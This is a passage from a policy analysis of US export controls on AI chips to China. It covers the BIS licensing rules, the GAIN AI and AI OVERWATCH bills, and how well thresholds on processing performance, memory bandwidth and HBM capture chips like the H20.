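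An independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the country, though it can test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It has to confirm that TPP, both bandwidths and the co-packaged DRAM capacity are no higher than the values in the application. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to the lenient review until they find another qualified laboratory.

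Until then, BIS had taken TPP from the manufacturer's own brochure, so this is a much stricter check. The rule doesn't prescribe a method, and bandwidth may be awkward to measure. A benchmark shows only how fast the memory went in that test, and real programs often fall well short of the theoretical peak, as in Adiletta and colleagues' measurements on the H100. A slow result therefore doesn't prove that the chip can't go faster. The laboratory would probably also have to check the hardware, since peak bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. (The H100's 3,350 gigabytes per second comes from 5,120 connections at about 5.2 gigabits per second each.)

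BIS also limits the total TPP of a model's exports to China and Macau to 50 percent of the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If a company has sold 400,000 units in the United States, it can send up to 200,000 to China. The maximum is zero for a model sold only in China, so a version made for the Chinese market, like the H20, couldn't use this route even if its TPP were high enough to need it. BIS's summary of the rule also restricts the route to chips that were commercially available in the United States on the day of publication, but the amended regulation has no such cut-off date.

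Most of the other conditions concern supply and customers. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If a buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

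These conditions are harder for a seller of H200s to meet than the bandwidth limit. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in its last quarter from less advanced chips. Faisal doesn't say why the H200 sales stopped.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 six senators from both parties, led by the Republican Jim Banks, proposed to put the test from the letters into a statute, which only Congress could change, whereas BIS can withdraw a letter or amend a rule itself. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "advanced integrated circuit" as a chip or other product that BIS classifies under 3A090 or the related entry for computers, or something functionally equivalent. It then adds four technical tests, and a chip has to meet only one of them.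 Three use TPP and performance density and cover the same ground as 3A090. The fourth is a bandwidth test with no minimum TPP, and its limits of 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 gigabytes per second are the same ones that Intel reportedly gave its customers. An H20 would meet only the bandwidth test.

A company would need a licence to sell such a chip to a buyer that is in China or certain other countries, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. It would also have to certify that American customers had a chance to buy the chip first. The seller would have to announce the planned sale, give American buyers at least 15 business days to respond, and give priority to those who wanted the chips. It could not have a backlog of American orders or offer foreign buyers a better price. BIS would have to refuse any application without this certification.

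The bill takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090 but doesn't define either kind of bandwidth, so it's unclear whether a link's bandwidth counts in one direction or both. For example, a chip might have 1,000 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth and a link that carries 450 in each direction. It would need a licence if both directions count, for a sum of 1,900, but not if only one does, for a sum of 1,450. BIS would probably apply the two-way definition from its January 2026 rule, which came after this bill, but the bill doesn't require it to.

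The bill exempts chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres, even if a buyer installs them in one. Without that exemption, a bandwidth test with no minimum TPP would cover consumer chips such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which has 1,792 gigabytes per second of GDDR bandwidth. The exemption is broader than the one BIS uses in 3A090, which stops at a TPP of 4,800. A gaming card above that level would be outside the GAIN AI Act, although its maker would still need an ordinary BIS licence to sell it to China.

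The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. The NDAA sets US defence policy, and legislators often attach other bills to it because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), the Senate passed its version by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, with the GAIN AI Act in a group of amendments it considered uncontroversial.

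The GAIN AI Act did not become law. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, a news summary, lists Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents and Microsoft among its supporters, and notes that the House version of the defence bill didn't contain it. Faisal recounts that Nvidia lobbied against the act with support from the White House.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

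The next bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, keeps the bandwidth test but attaches different consequences to it. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsors the House version, H.R. 6875. Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on 30 April 2026 with Warren and four other senators. The Senate version (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a class of "covered" chips and a subset of them called "restricted" chips.

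| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPP alone | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 |
| Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Same limits | The TPP and density limits for covered chips |
| DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or their sum (GB/s) | 1,400, 1,100 or 1,700 | No test |

As in the GAIN AI Act, a chip needs to meet only one of the technical tests to be covered, and products that BIS classifies under 3A090 are covered as well. The bill's restricted class uses the same TPP figure as BIS's January 2026 rule, 21,000, but has no bandwidth threshold, whereas the rule also sets one at 6,500 gigabytes per second.

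The H200 is covered but not restricted, because it was on sale before 2026, its TPP of 15,832 is below 21,000, and its density of 19.45 is below 21. A new chip with identical specifications would be restricted. The H20 is covered only because of its bandwidth. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density wouldn't be restricted even if its memory were several times as fast.

In June 2026, Mast filed a version of the bill with the same two definitions as an amendment to the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would require BIS to deny every application to sell a restricted chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or a company based in any of them. BIS could still grant a licence for a covered chip, but it would have to send Congress the application and a set of certifications at least 30 days in advance. One certification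 would have to state that the sale won't harm US national security, and another would cover the supply of chips to American buyers, including components such as HBM. Congress could use the 30 days to pass a joint resolution against the sale.

The bill would also temporarily ban exports of all covered chips to the countries concerned. It would cancel existing licences for those countries and require BIS to reject new applications within one business day. The ban would last until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning what the bill calls the artificial intelligence race. The House text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the ban would depend on how long the department takes to write it. During the ban, a chip covered only because of its memory bandwidth would be as unavailable to Chinese buyers as a restricted chip.

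Both classes in both versions exempt chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. Both versions also exempt CPUs and similar processors, which the GAIN AI Act did not. Without this exemption, the bandwidth test might cover ordinary server CPUs, which can have a lot of memory and input-output bandwidth but a modest TPP.

The drafting gap from the GAIN AI Act is still there. The U.S. Senate bill fixes the meaning of TPP and performance density as BIS defined them on 1 January 2026, so that the agency can't weaken the limits by changing the formula. It has no such protection for the bandwidth figures. BIS published its definitions of total DRAM bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth two weeks after that date, and the bill doesn't refer to them. (BIS could also change the limits themselves, but only after a waiting period.)

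### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Like the GAIN AI Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act has moved forward through the defence bill. On 14 July 2026 Senator Jim Banks announced that the Act had been included in the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027. In his office's announcement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he presents it as a way to reinforce President Trump's existing policy on exports of the most advanced chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that the office reposted the next day, was more cautious. It placed the Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced its own version of the Act, but Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

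Three months later, the full Senate still had no version of its own. In mid-October, an American Enterprise Institute overview, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described three chip measures as slated for "possible inclusion".

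Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee was the last committee chair whose agreement the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that he first signalled support for the bills on 3 December 2026. By Faisal's account, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills in the defense bill. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

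Nvidia seems to have softened its position since 2025. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Banks put the company's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act at $5 million and asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, why he now supported the legislation. Huang did not recall making the comment in question.

On 4 December the negotiators had not yet released the text of the combined defence bill, though Faisal, citing Bloomberg, expected it within days. It is therefore still unknown whether the bandwidth test has survived. News reports don't help much, because they describe the AI OVERWATCH Act as a ban on chips of the calibre of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. That part of the Act concerns restricted chips, to which the bandwidth test never applied. The reports also mention a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips, the covered chips, but reporters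 haven't described how the latest version defines these.

At least one detail suggests that the text has changed since the summer. According to the July report, the ban on the most advanced chips is being shortened from two years to 18 months, and Faisal also gives 18 months. The June amendment sets no end date for that ban. Its closest provision is that BIS must wait 24 months after the strategy is delivered before it can change the technical limits. The negotiators may have shortened that wait or written a separate time limit.

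If the final definition of a covered chip leaves out the bandwidth test, chips like the H20 will probably fall outside the Act, and the April 2025 letters will be the only basis for the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. If the definition keeps the test and the bill keeps the temporary ban, BIS will have to stop licensing such chips for China until the Commerce Department delivers its strategy. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill and the president sign it.

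## Which chips does each measure catch, and do combined measures work better?

A TPP test misses chips like the H20, which calculate slowly but read memory fast, while a bandwidth test misses chips that calculate fast but read memory slowly. A rule that requires a licence when a chip exceeds either limit catches both kinds, along with some gaming cards, but it only roughly predicts how fast a chip will do a particular job. Other combinations of the measures can predict speed better, though each gives chip designers a new number to design around.

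### Nine chips under three tests

The table below applies three tests to nine chips: the TPP and density thresholds in 3A090, the bandwidth limits that Intel reportedly gave its customers, and the ceilings in the January 2026 rule. Most of the figures are the manufacturers' advertised peaks. The B200's TPP and DRAM bandwidth come from IFP's figures for a server with eight B200s. The interconnect column follows BIS's definition, so it counts both directions and includes PCIe, the standard connection between a chip and its host computer. On an H20, H100 or H200, PCIe adds 128 gigabytes per second to NVLink's 900.

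The rows for the B30A and MI308X are less certain than the rest. The B30A is a half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia reportedly planned for China and that the Trump administration decided not to allow. Its figures come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which relied on press reports. Public figures for AMD's MI308X are incomplete, so its results are inferred from AMD's April 2025 announcement that it now needed a licence to sell the chip in China.

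| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP with density | 1,400/1,100/1,700 test | January 2026 ceilings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1,028 | Missed | Caught | Not applicable |
| MI308X | Incomplete data | Incomplete data | Incomplete data | Missed | Caught | Not applicable |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | 128 | Caught | Caught, unless exempt | Case by case |
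| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 1,028 | Caught | Caught | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 1,028 | Caught | Caught | Case by case |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | 1,024 | Caught | Caught | Case by case |
| Gaudi 3 | 29,360 | 3,700 | 1,328 | Caught | Caught | Presumption of denial |
| B30A | About 30,000 | 4,000 | Unknown | Caught | Caught | Presumption of denial |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,928 | Caught | Caught | Presumption of denial |

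The first two tests disagree only about the H20 and the MI308X, the two chips designed for the Chinese market under the 2023 thresholds. Intel had similar plans. According to TweakTown's *Intel rumored to launch cut-down AI chips for China*, the Chinese versions of Gaudi 3 were to keep the original's 128 gigabytes of memory and 3.7 terabytes per second of bandwidth. All three companies seem to have found the same gap in the TPP test, which a bandwidth limit closes.

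Every chip with a known DRAM bandwidth exceeds 1,400 gigabytes per second, so the limits on the interconnect and on the sum don't change these results. The test also gives the same result for a gaming card and a B200, although the B200 has more than four times the memory bandwidth and five times the TPP.

The bandwidth test couldn't replace the TPP test either. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card with GDDR memory, has a TPP of 5,864 and needs a licence under 3A090. But its DRAM bandwidth is 864 gigabytes per second and its PCIe connection adds 64, so it would fall well below all three bandwidth limits. Neither test catches the old V100. By IFP's server figures, it has about 1,125 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth, and its links don't bring the sum up to 1,700.

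The January ceilings sort the chips differently, because they affect only how the agency reviews applications. They are just above the MI325X's figures, and Tom's Hardware also concluded that the rule was meant to allow specific products. The bandwidth ceiling doesn't change the outcome for any chip in the table. The B200 exceeds both ceilings, while Gaudi 3 and the B30A exceed only the TPP ceiling.

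### Gaming cards

Rules based on processing performance already had trouble with gaming cards. Bill Drexel of CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, said that a test of computing power alone would be simpler than looking for a sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth. But such a test would also have to cover less powerful chips, which could affect the graphics processors used in video games. The October 2023 rule did catch one. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* calculates a TPP of 5,280 for the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, and reports that Nvidia could no longer ship it to China. (The rule did leave a lighter route open. CSET notes that the licence exception for less advanced chips also covers chips not meant for data centres.)

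Gaming cards' memory has only recently become fast enough for the 1,400 limit to matter. The RTX 3090 of 2020 has 936 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth and the RTX 4090 has 1,008. The RTX 5090, with a newer kind of GDDR, has 1,792. Its TPP already means it needs a licence, but Nvidia also made a version for China, the RTX 5090 D, with the same memory and a TPP of about 4,750, just under the 4,800 at which 3A090 starts to cover gaming cards. Only a bandwidth test would catch that version.

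In August 2025 Nvidia introduced a second version for China with the same calculating speed but only 1,344 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth. Adding PCIe brings the total to 1,472, so the card stays under all three limits in the letters. The bills in Congress would exempt gaming cards from the bandwidth test. The letter Nvidia received may not, since Nvidia would otherwise have had little reason to slow the memory down, although it could have been acting out of caution.

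An exemption for gaming cards doesn't stop buyers from using them for AI. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) cites reports that Chinese users were running AI work on RTX 3090s and 4090s. Nvidia's drivers stop 4090s from exchanging data directly, which makes large groups of them less efficient, but in 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. released drivers that remove this restriction. Three RTX 5090s would have as much memory as an H20 (96 gigabytes) and more combined bandwidth (5,376 gigabytes per second). They would lose some of that bandwidth advantage on a model split between them, because they would need to communicate over PCIe, which is far slower than NVLink.

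Interconnect bandwidth might be a better way to tell the two kinds of chip apart. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the data-centre criterion in the 2023 rule as aimed at chips designed for networking in large systems. An RTX 5090 has 128 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, and every data-centre chip in the table with a known figure has more than 1,000. A rule could exempt chips with slow interconnects instead of relying on marketing. That would also exempt the L40S from the memory bandwidth test, which it passes anyway.

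### Either limit or both

The simplest way to combine TPP with bandwidth is to require a licence when a chip exceeds either limit. Companies that received the April 2025 letters already face such a rule, because they must also comply with 3A090.

Under an either-limit rule, a designer does best by going right up to every limit. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 2,399, a die large enough to keep its density below 3.2, 1,399 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth and 300 of interconnect bandwidth. In the 70-gigabyte example, it would take 50 milliseconds to generate a token for a single user, compared with 17.5 on an H20. But at batch sizes of 107 or more, its computing speed would be the bottleneck, and it would produce as many tokens per second as an H20. For an operator that can run batches this large, the bandwidth limit barely reduces throughput, at least while the KV caches are small.

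The alternative is to require a licence only if a chip exceeds both limits, as the 2022 rule did with TPP and interconnect bandwidth. A designer can then avoid the control by cutting whichever specification the customer will miss less and leaving the other as high as possible. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how loose that rule was by comparing Nvidia's best chip, the B300, with the best Nvidia chip outside the controls. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip left uncontrolled by the 2022 thresholds, and 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip left uncontrolled by the thresholds in force in 2025.

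They note that their comparison leaves out memory. By IFP's figures, a B300 has 8,000 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth, only twice as much as the H20, which was the best exportable chip in the second comparison.

A rule that restricts only chips exceeding both a TPP limit and a DRAM bandwidth limit would probably fail faster than the 2022 version did, because engineers already have commercial reasons to design chips that are strong in only one of the two. Zhang and colleagues designed a prefill chip to go with their decode chip. The prefill chip does matrix calculations roughly twice as fast as a simulated H100, with less memory bandwidth and a die of similar size. The decode chip needs 36 percent less die area than the H100 and is slower mainly at batch sizes of 256 or more. *HBM Is Not All You Need* likewise finds that the most cost-efficient design pairs chips with GDDR for prefill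 and chips with HBM for decode.

A company could keep one chip of each pair under the TPP limit and the other under the bandwidth limit, and neither would need a licence. The buyer would have to spend time moving the KV cache from one chip to the other after prefill. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) estimates that a mixed system can still answer sooner than a system with one kind of chip if the answer is long enough to make up for the transfer. The estimate was calculated because nobody had built the mixed system.

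### Adding the two bandwidths

The limit of 1,700 gigabytes per second applies to the sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth, so it weights the two equally. DRAM bandwidth usually matters far more for generating text.

If the 70-billion-weight Llama is stored at one byte per weight and split evenly over eight chips, each chip reads its own 8.75 gigabytes of weights from DRAM at each step. The chips must also combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers. With a batch size of 32, each chip sends and receives about 0.15 gigabytes per step, roughly one sixtieth of what it reads from DRAM.

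Two chips with the same sum of 1,699 can decode at different speeds. The first has 1,399 of DRAM bandwidth and 300 of interconnect bandwidth, or 150 in each direction. It needs 6.3 milliseconds to read its weights and about 1 millisecond to exchange results. The second has 601 of DRAM bandwidth and 1,098 of interconnect bandwidth, and needs 14.6 milliseconds to read and 0.3 to exchange. These figures leave out the KV cache, computation time and the delay in starting each exchange. The first chip is about twice as fast, although they count the same under the rule. A designer who wants fast decode should therefore put as much of the allowance as possible into DRAM, up to the separate limit of 1,400.

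A rule could give interconnect bandwidth a lower weight in the sum, but the right weight depends on the AI model. Industry experts told IFP that dense models and small mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) lose little or nothing when fast links join only eight chips. For large mixture-of-experts models at typical commercial speeds, they estimated that an H200 limited to eight-chip groups has 2.5 to 5 times worse price-performance than the newest Blackwell systems, which link 72 chips. Neither the sum nor the interconnect limit counts how many chips the links can join, so both would miss an upgrade from 8 to 72 chips at the same speed per chip.

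Leaving out the interconnect would also be wrong. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that hosting the 70-billion-weight Llama took between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the type of chip. Groq's chip was among the best choices for decode when the researchers assumed that chips communicated instantly, but not once they counted the delays. Still, the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth is more useful for stopping designers from relabelling memory traffic as interconnect traffic than as a measure of performance.

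### Ratios

A ratio of DRAM bandwidth to TPP would single out the H20. It has 1.69 gigabytes per second for each unit of TPP, compared with 0.30 for the H200, 0.29 for the MI325X, 0.27 for the RTX 5090 and 0.21 for the H100.

A designer can lower the ratio of memory bandwidth to TPP by adding processing performance. If the limit were 1, Nvidia could bring the H20 into compliance by raising its TPP to just over 4,000, which would make it a better chip. A ratio limit only makes sense together with a TPP limit. With a TPP limit of 2,400 and a ratio limit of 1, no chip could have more than 2,400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and a chip with a TPP of 1,200 could have at most 1,200. Unlike a flat bandwidth limit, this combination would also catch an H20 cut into four small chips. But it would catch many ordinary server CPUs too, unless the rule exempted them.

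If past trends continue, a fixed limit on the ratio of memory bandwidth to calculating speed that only just catches today's memory-heavy chips would also catch fewer of their successors. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit calculating speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, that ratio halves about every two and a half years.

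The existing rules already contain a ratio, performance density, which rewards designers for using more silicon than the job needs. If Nvidia had put the H20's processing units on a die 36 percent smaller, as in the decode chip that Zhang and colleagues designed, its performance density would have risen from 2.9 to about 4.5 and the chip would have fallen under paragraph b.2. August Ning's 2025 thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, describes the current rules as seemingly counterintuitive to how architects normally design chips.

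Multiplying TPP by bandwidth would at least avoid rewarding designers for adding more of either. But a low value of one can offset a high value of the other. For example, an RTX 5090 would score about 27 percent higher than an H20.

### Time on a reference workload

Another approach is to define a standard job and estimate how long each chip would take to do it. The government could calculate that time from advertised figures, as it does with TPP, without running the job.

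The next table does this for the 70-gigabyte model, using the roofline model with 2,000-token prompts, 500-token answers and 8-bit calculations. It leaves out the KV cache. It also omits the RTX 5090, because the 70-gigabyte model doesn't fit in its 32 gigabytes of memory, and the MI308X, because its figures are incomplete. The B30A's calculating speed is half of IFP's figure for the B300.

| Chip | One user (seconds) | 32 users at once (seconds) |
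| --- | --- | --- |
| B200 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| MI325X | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| H200 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| B30A | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| Gaudi 3 | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| H20 | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| H100 | 10.6 | 15.0 |

With 32 users, the H20 loses its slight lead over the H100 and takes 2.6 times as long, mostly because it has 32 prompts to process. The H200 finishes before Gaudi 3 and the B30A in both columns, yet under the January 2026 rule the H200 gets case-by-case review and the other two face a presumption of denial. This is partly because the B30A's high TPP comes from 4-bit calculations, which this job doesn't use.

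How chips rank depends largely on the job they are given. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* compared graphics processors with GroqRack, a system of Groq's chips, by running Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on both. The graphics processors were up to 39 times faster at prefill, while GroqRack took a quarter of the time per token during decode. At larger batch sizes, the graphics processors regained the lead in total output.

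A time limit gives designers an incentive to make a chip that is slow at the reference job and fast at everything else. If the job had only one user, the H20 and the H100 would score within 10 percent of each other, but a designer who copied the H100's balance of computing power and bandwidth could get nearly seven times the H20's output at large batch sizes. The limit would be harder to evade if the government used several reference jobs and required a licence for any chip that was fast at one or more of them. It would still have to update the jobs as models change, and companies would lobby over each one.

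Measuring the time on real hardware would avoid the roofline model's overly optimistic estimates, but the result would also depend on the software. An exporter would have a reason to submit slow software for the test, which the buyer could later replace with faster software.

### How well do combined measures predict performance?

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) is the most direct research on this question. Ning and Wentzlaff simulated a large range of chip designs to find out what designers could achieve within the US limits on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density, and how regulators could write better limits.

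The best compliant designs were 4 percent better at prefill and 27 percent better at decode than a restricted baseline device. The larger gain at decode is expected, because those rules limited TPP but not memory bandwidth. The result supports the view that the H20's design did not arise by chance and that engineers at other companies would have found similar designs.

Ning and Wentzlaff then looked at how well a chip's specifications predict its performance. When they added limits on architectural features to the existing measures, the performance range of the remaining designs was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical compute performance alone.

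That number means that a regulator who knew the combined measure could predict a design's performance much more precisely. If designs with the same TPP took anywhere from 10 to 52.4 milliseconds per token, for example, a range 42.4 times narrower would span 1 millisecond. The number doesn't mean that chips under a combined limit would be 42 times slower, or that the limit would be 42 times as effective at keeping computing power out of China.

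The factor is also an "up to" figure, and it depends heavily on which designs are compared. In the 70-gigabyte example, chips with the H20's TPP and between 1,000 and 4,000 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth take 17.5 to 70 milliseconds per token for one user. If a rule also restricts bandwidth to between 3,900 and 4,000 gigabytes per second, the range shrinks to less than half a millisecond, over 100 times narrower. Any measure that includes bandwidth will predict decode at small batch sizes far better than TPP does. A combined measure would improve less on TPP at predicting prefill, where TPP already works well.

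Other simulations show why it helps to consider how a chip's processing units are arranged, since the arrangement can affect decode speed as well as prefill speed. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) compared several designs with the processor in Nvidia's A100, using one layer of the language model GPT-3 at a batch size of 8. One design with a much smaller die took 3.25 times as long for prefill but was only 0.1 percent slower at decode. Another, with larger processing cores, was 12.4 percent slower at prefill and 30.8 percent slower at decode.

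Ning and Wentzlaff also propose distinguishing data-centre chips from other chips by their architectural features instead of their marketing. Regulators could write limits that allow good gaming cards but make them inherently poor at AI work. The RTX 5090 D suggests this is feasible, since Nvidia cut its advertised AI performance by about 29 percent without reducing the number of general-purpose graphics cores. A hardware limit would also be harder to undo than the driver lock that Tiny Corp. removed.

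Simulation can't show whether such a rule would work in practice. A simulator may be less accurate for unusual, unbuilt designs than for existing chips, and a new rule would encourage those unusual designs. A search also covers only the features that the researchers chose to vary. A regulator needs to know how fast a chip can be and still pass the test, and a well-funded company that wants to sell to China may find a faster one outside the range that the researchers searched. Simulated designs don't show whether a company could make the chip at a profit either, or whether an inspector could verify its internal features as easily as a published specification.

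## Should the amount or presence of high-bandwidth memory be a test?

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip and how many users the chip can serve at once. But a limit in gigabytes would be a weak export criterion by itself, because a buyer can get more gigabytes by adding chips or by using ordinary DRAM, which is slower but cheap. Restricting data-centre chips that contain HBM would work better and would cover the H20, though it would have much the same effect as a bandwidth limit and would be harder to adjust.

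### How many users fit on one chip

The memory that the weights leave free holds the KV caches, one for each sequence. The 70-billion-weight Llama has 80 layers, and at each layer it stores a "key" and a "value" for every token. Each of these consists of 8 groups of 128 numbers:

numbers stored per token = 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840

At 8 bits per number, that is about 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.31 gigabytes for a sequence of 8,000 tokens.

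The weights take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. That leaves 10 gigabytes on an H100, enough for 7 sequences of 8,000 tokens, and 26 gigabytes on an H20, enough for 19. The H20 has only 20 percent more memory, but it can hold 2.7 times as many sequences because the weights fill most of the memory on both chips. If the serving software also needed 4 gigabytes of working memory, the H100 would have room for 4 sequences and the H20 for 16.

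Under the roofline model, ignoring working memory, the H100 reads 79 gigabytes of weights and caches per step in 23.6 milliseconds and produces about 300 tokens per second in total. The H20 reads 95 gigabytes in 23.7 milliseconds and produces about 800. Each user gets 42 tokens per second on either chip. Most of the H20's advantage in total output comes from its memory capacity, since an H100 with the H20's bandwidth but still 80 gigabytes of memory would produce only about 350.

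In the earlier example, which left out the KV cache, the H100 caught up with the H20 at a batch size of about 44. With 8,000-token sequences, a single H100 runs out of memory well below that batch size. To overtake the H20, it would have to fit about 50 sequences into its spare 10 gigabytes, which limits each sequence to about 1,200 tokens.

Extra capacity does little for the speed of each answer. When its memory is full, a chip reads nearly all of it at every step, so a step takes roughly the capacity divided by the bandwidth. An H200 can hold 54 of these sequences and produces about 1,840 tokens per second in total, but each user gets only 34 because the chip has to read all 54 caches at every step.

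### Several chips sharing a model

The H20's advantage shrinks when an operator splits the model over several chips, because the chips then share one copy of the weights. The table assumes 8,000-token sequences, with as many processed at once as fit in memory, and leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging data.

| Number of chips | H100, sequences | H20, sequences | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
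| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 19 | 300 | 800 |
| 2 | 68 | 93 | 2,860 | 3,880 |
| 8 | 434 | 532 | 18,200 | 16,900 |

Two H100s can hold almost ten times as many sequences as one, since the second chip's memory is all available for caches. With eight chips, the H20s still have room for 23 percent more sequences than the H100s, but their calculating speed now holds them back and the H100s produce more. (The table counts only calculations with the weights. Including those with the cache would lower the eight H20s' output by about another 13 percent.)

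A limit on each chip's memory capacity would therefore hurt most where a model barely fits on one chip. A company that can buy eight chips and link them would hardly notice the difference between 80 and 96 gigabytes per chip.

For larger models, memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips a buyer needs. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so all 671 billion weights have to be in memory even though each token uses only 37 billion. Five H100s could barely hold the weights, with no room for caches, and buyers usually purchase a server with eight, which Yuan and Long price at about $350,000. In an extreme case, Groq's chip has very fast memory but only 230 megabytes of it, all SRAM, so holding the same model would take about 1,700 chips.

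### The control on HBM sold as a component

The United States already restricts HBM, but mainly as a component for making chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added paragraph 3A090.c to the control list, which requires exporters to get a licence to send China any HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS presumes it will deny the licence if the buyer is a Chinese company.

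Memory bandwidth density is the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area, or by the area of its package if it has one. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H20, can deliver 819 gigabytes per second from an area of roughly 110 to 120 square millimetres, a density of about 7. The GDDR chips on an RTX 5090 each deliver 112 gigabytes per second from a package of about 170 square millimetres, a density of about 0.7. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

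BIS chose density over plain bandwidth for the same reason it uses performance density for processors. If the limit were 500 gigabytes per second per stack, a chip designer could avoid it by using twice as many stacks at half the speed. Halving both the bandwidth and the area of a stack would not avoid a density limit, because the density stays the same.

An exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3. A US or allied supplier can ship it without an individual licence if the company designing the finished chip buys it directly and the supplier sends it straight to the site that packages the chip. The finished chip must also stay below the TPP and performance density thresholds in 3A090. If the packaging site is not run by a US or allied company, it has to send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the stacks in them. The supplier must resolve any discrepancy above 1 percent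 before shipping more.

A temporary licence also depends on the finished product. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, it allows HBM to be used in any country once the memory is part of a product outside the advanced-chip entries. The licence expires on 31 December 2026.

### HBM inside a finished chip

Paragraph 3A090.c does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the 2024 rule as limiting HBM density on exportable chips, but a chip like the H20 could have HBM of any density without falling under 3A090.c.

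The question had come up before BIS wrote the rule. The July 2024 news report *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* said it was unclear whether China could still buy HBM bundled with AI chips, and that Samsung was supplying the HBM3 for the H20. BIS then decided that the rules for finished products were "sufficient to address the export control concerns" about the HBM inside them.

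That makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from making their own AI chips, which BIS gave as a main reason for the control. Huawei can't easily move the memory from an H20 to one of its own processors. But in the same rule, BIS also calls HBM critical to inference at scale, and an H20 buyer gets the HBM's full benefit for inference without removing it. The TPP test that BIS relied on does not measure that benefit.

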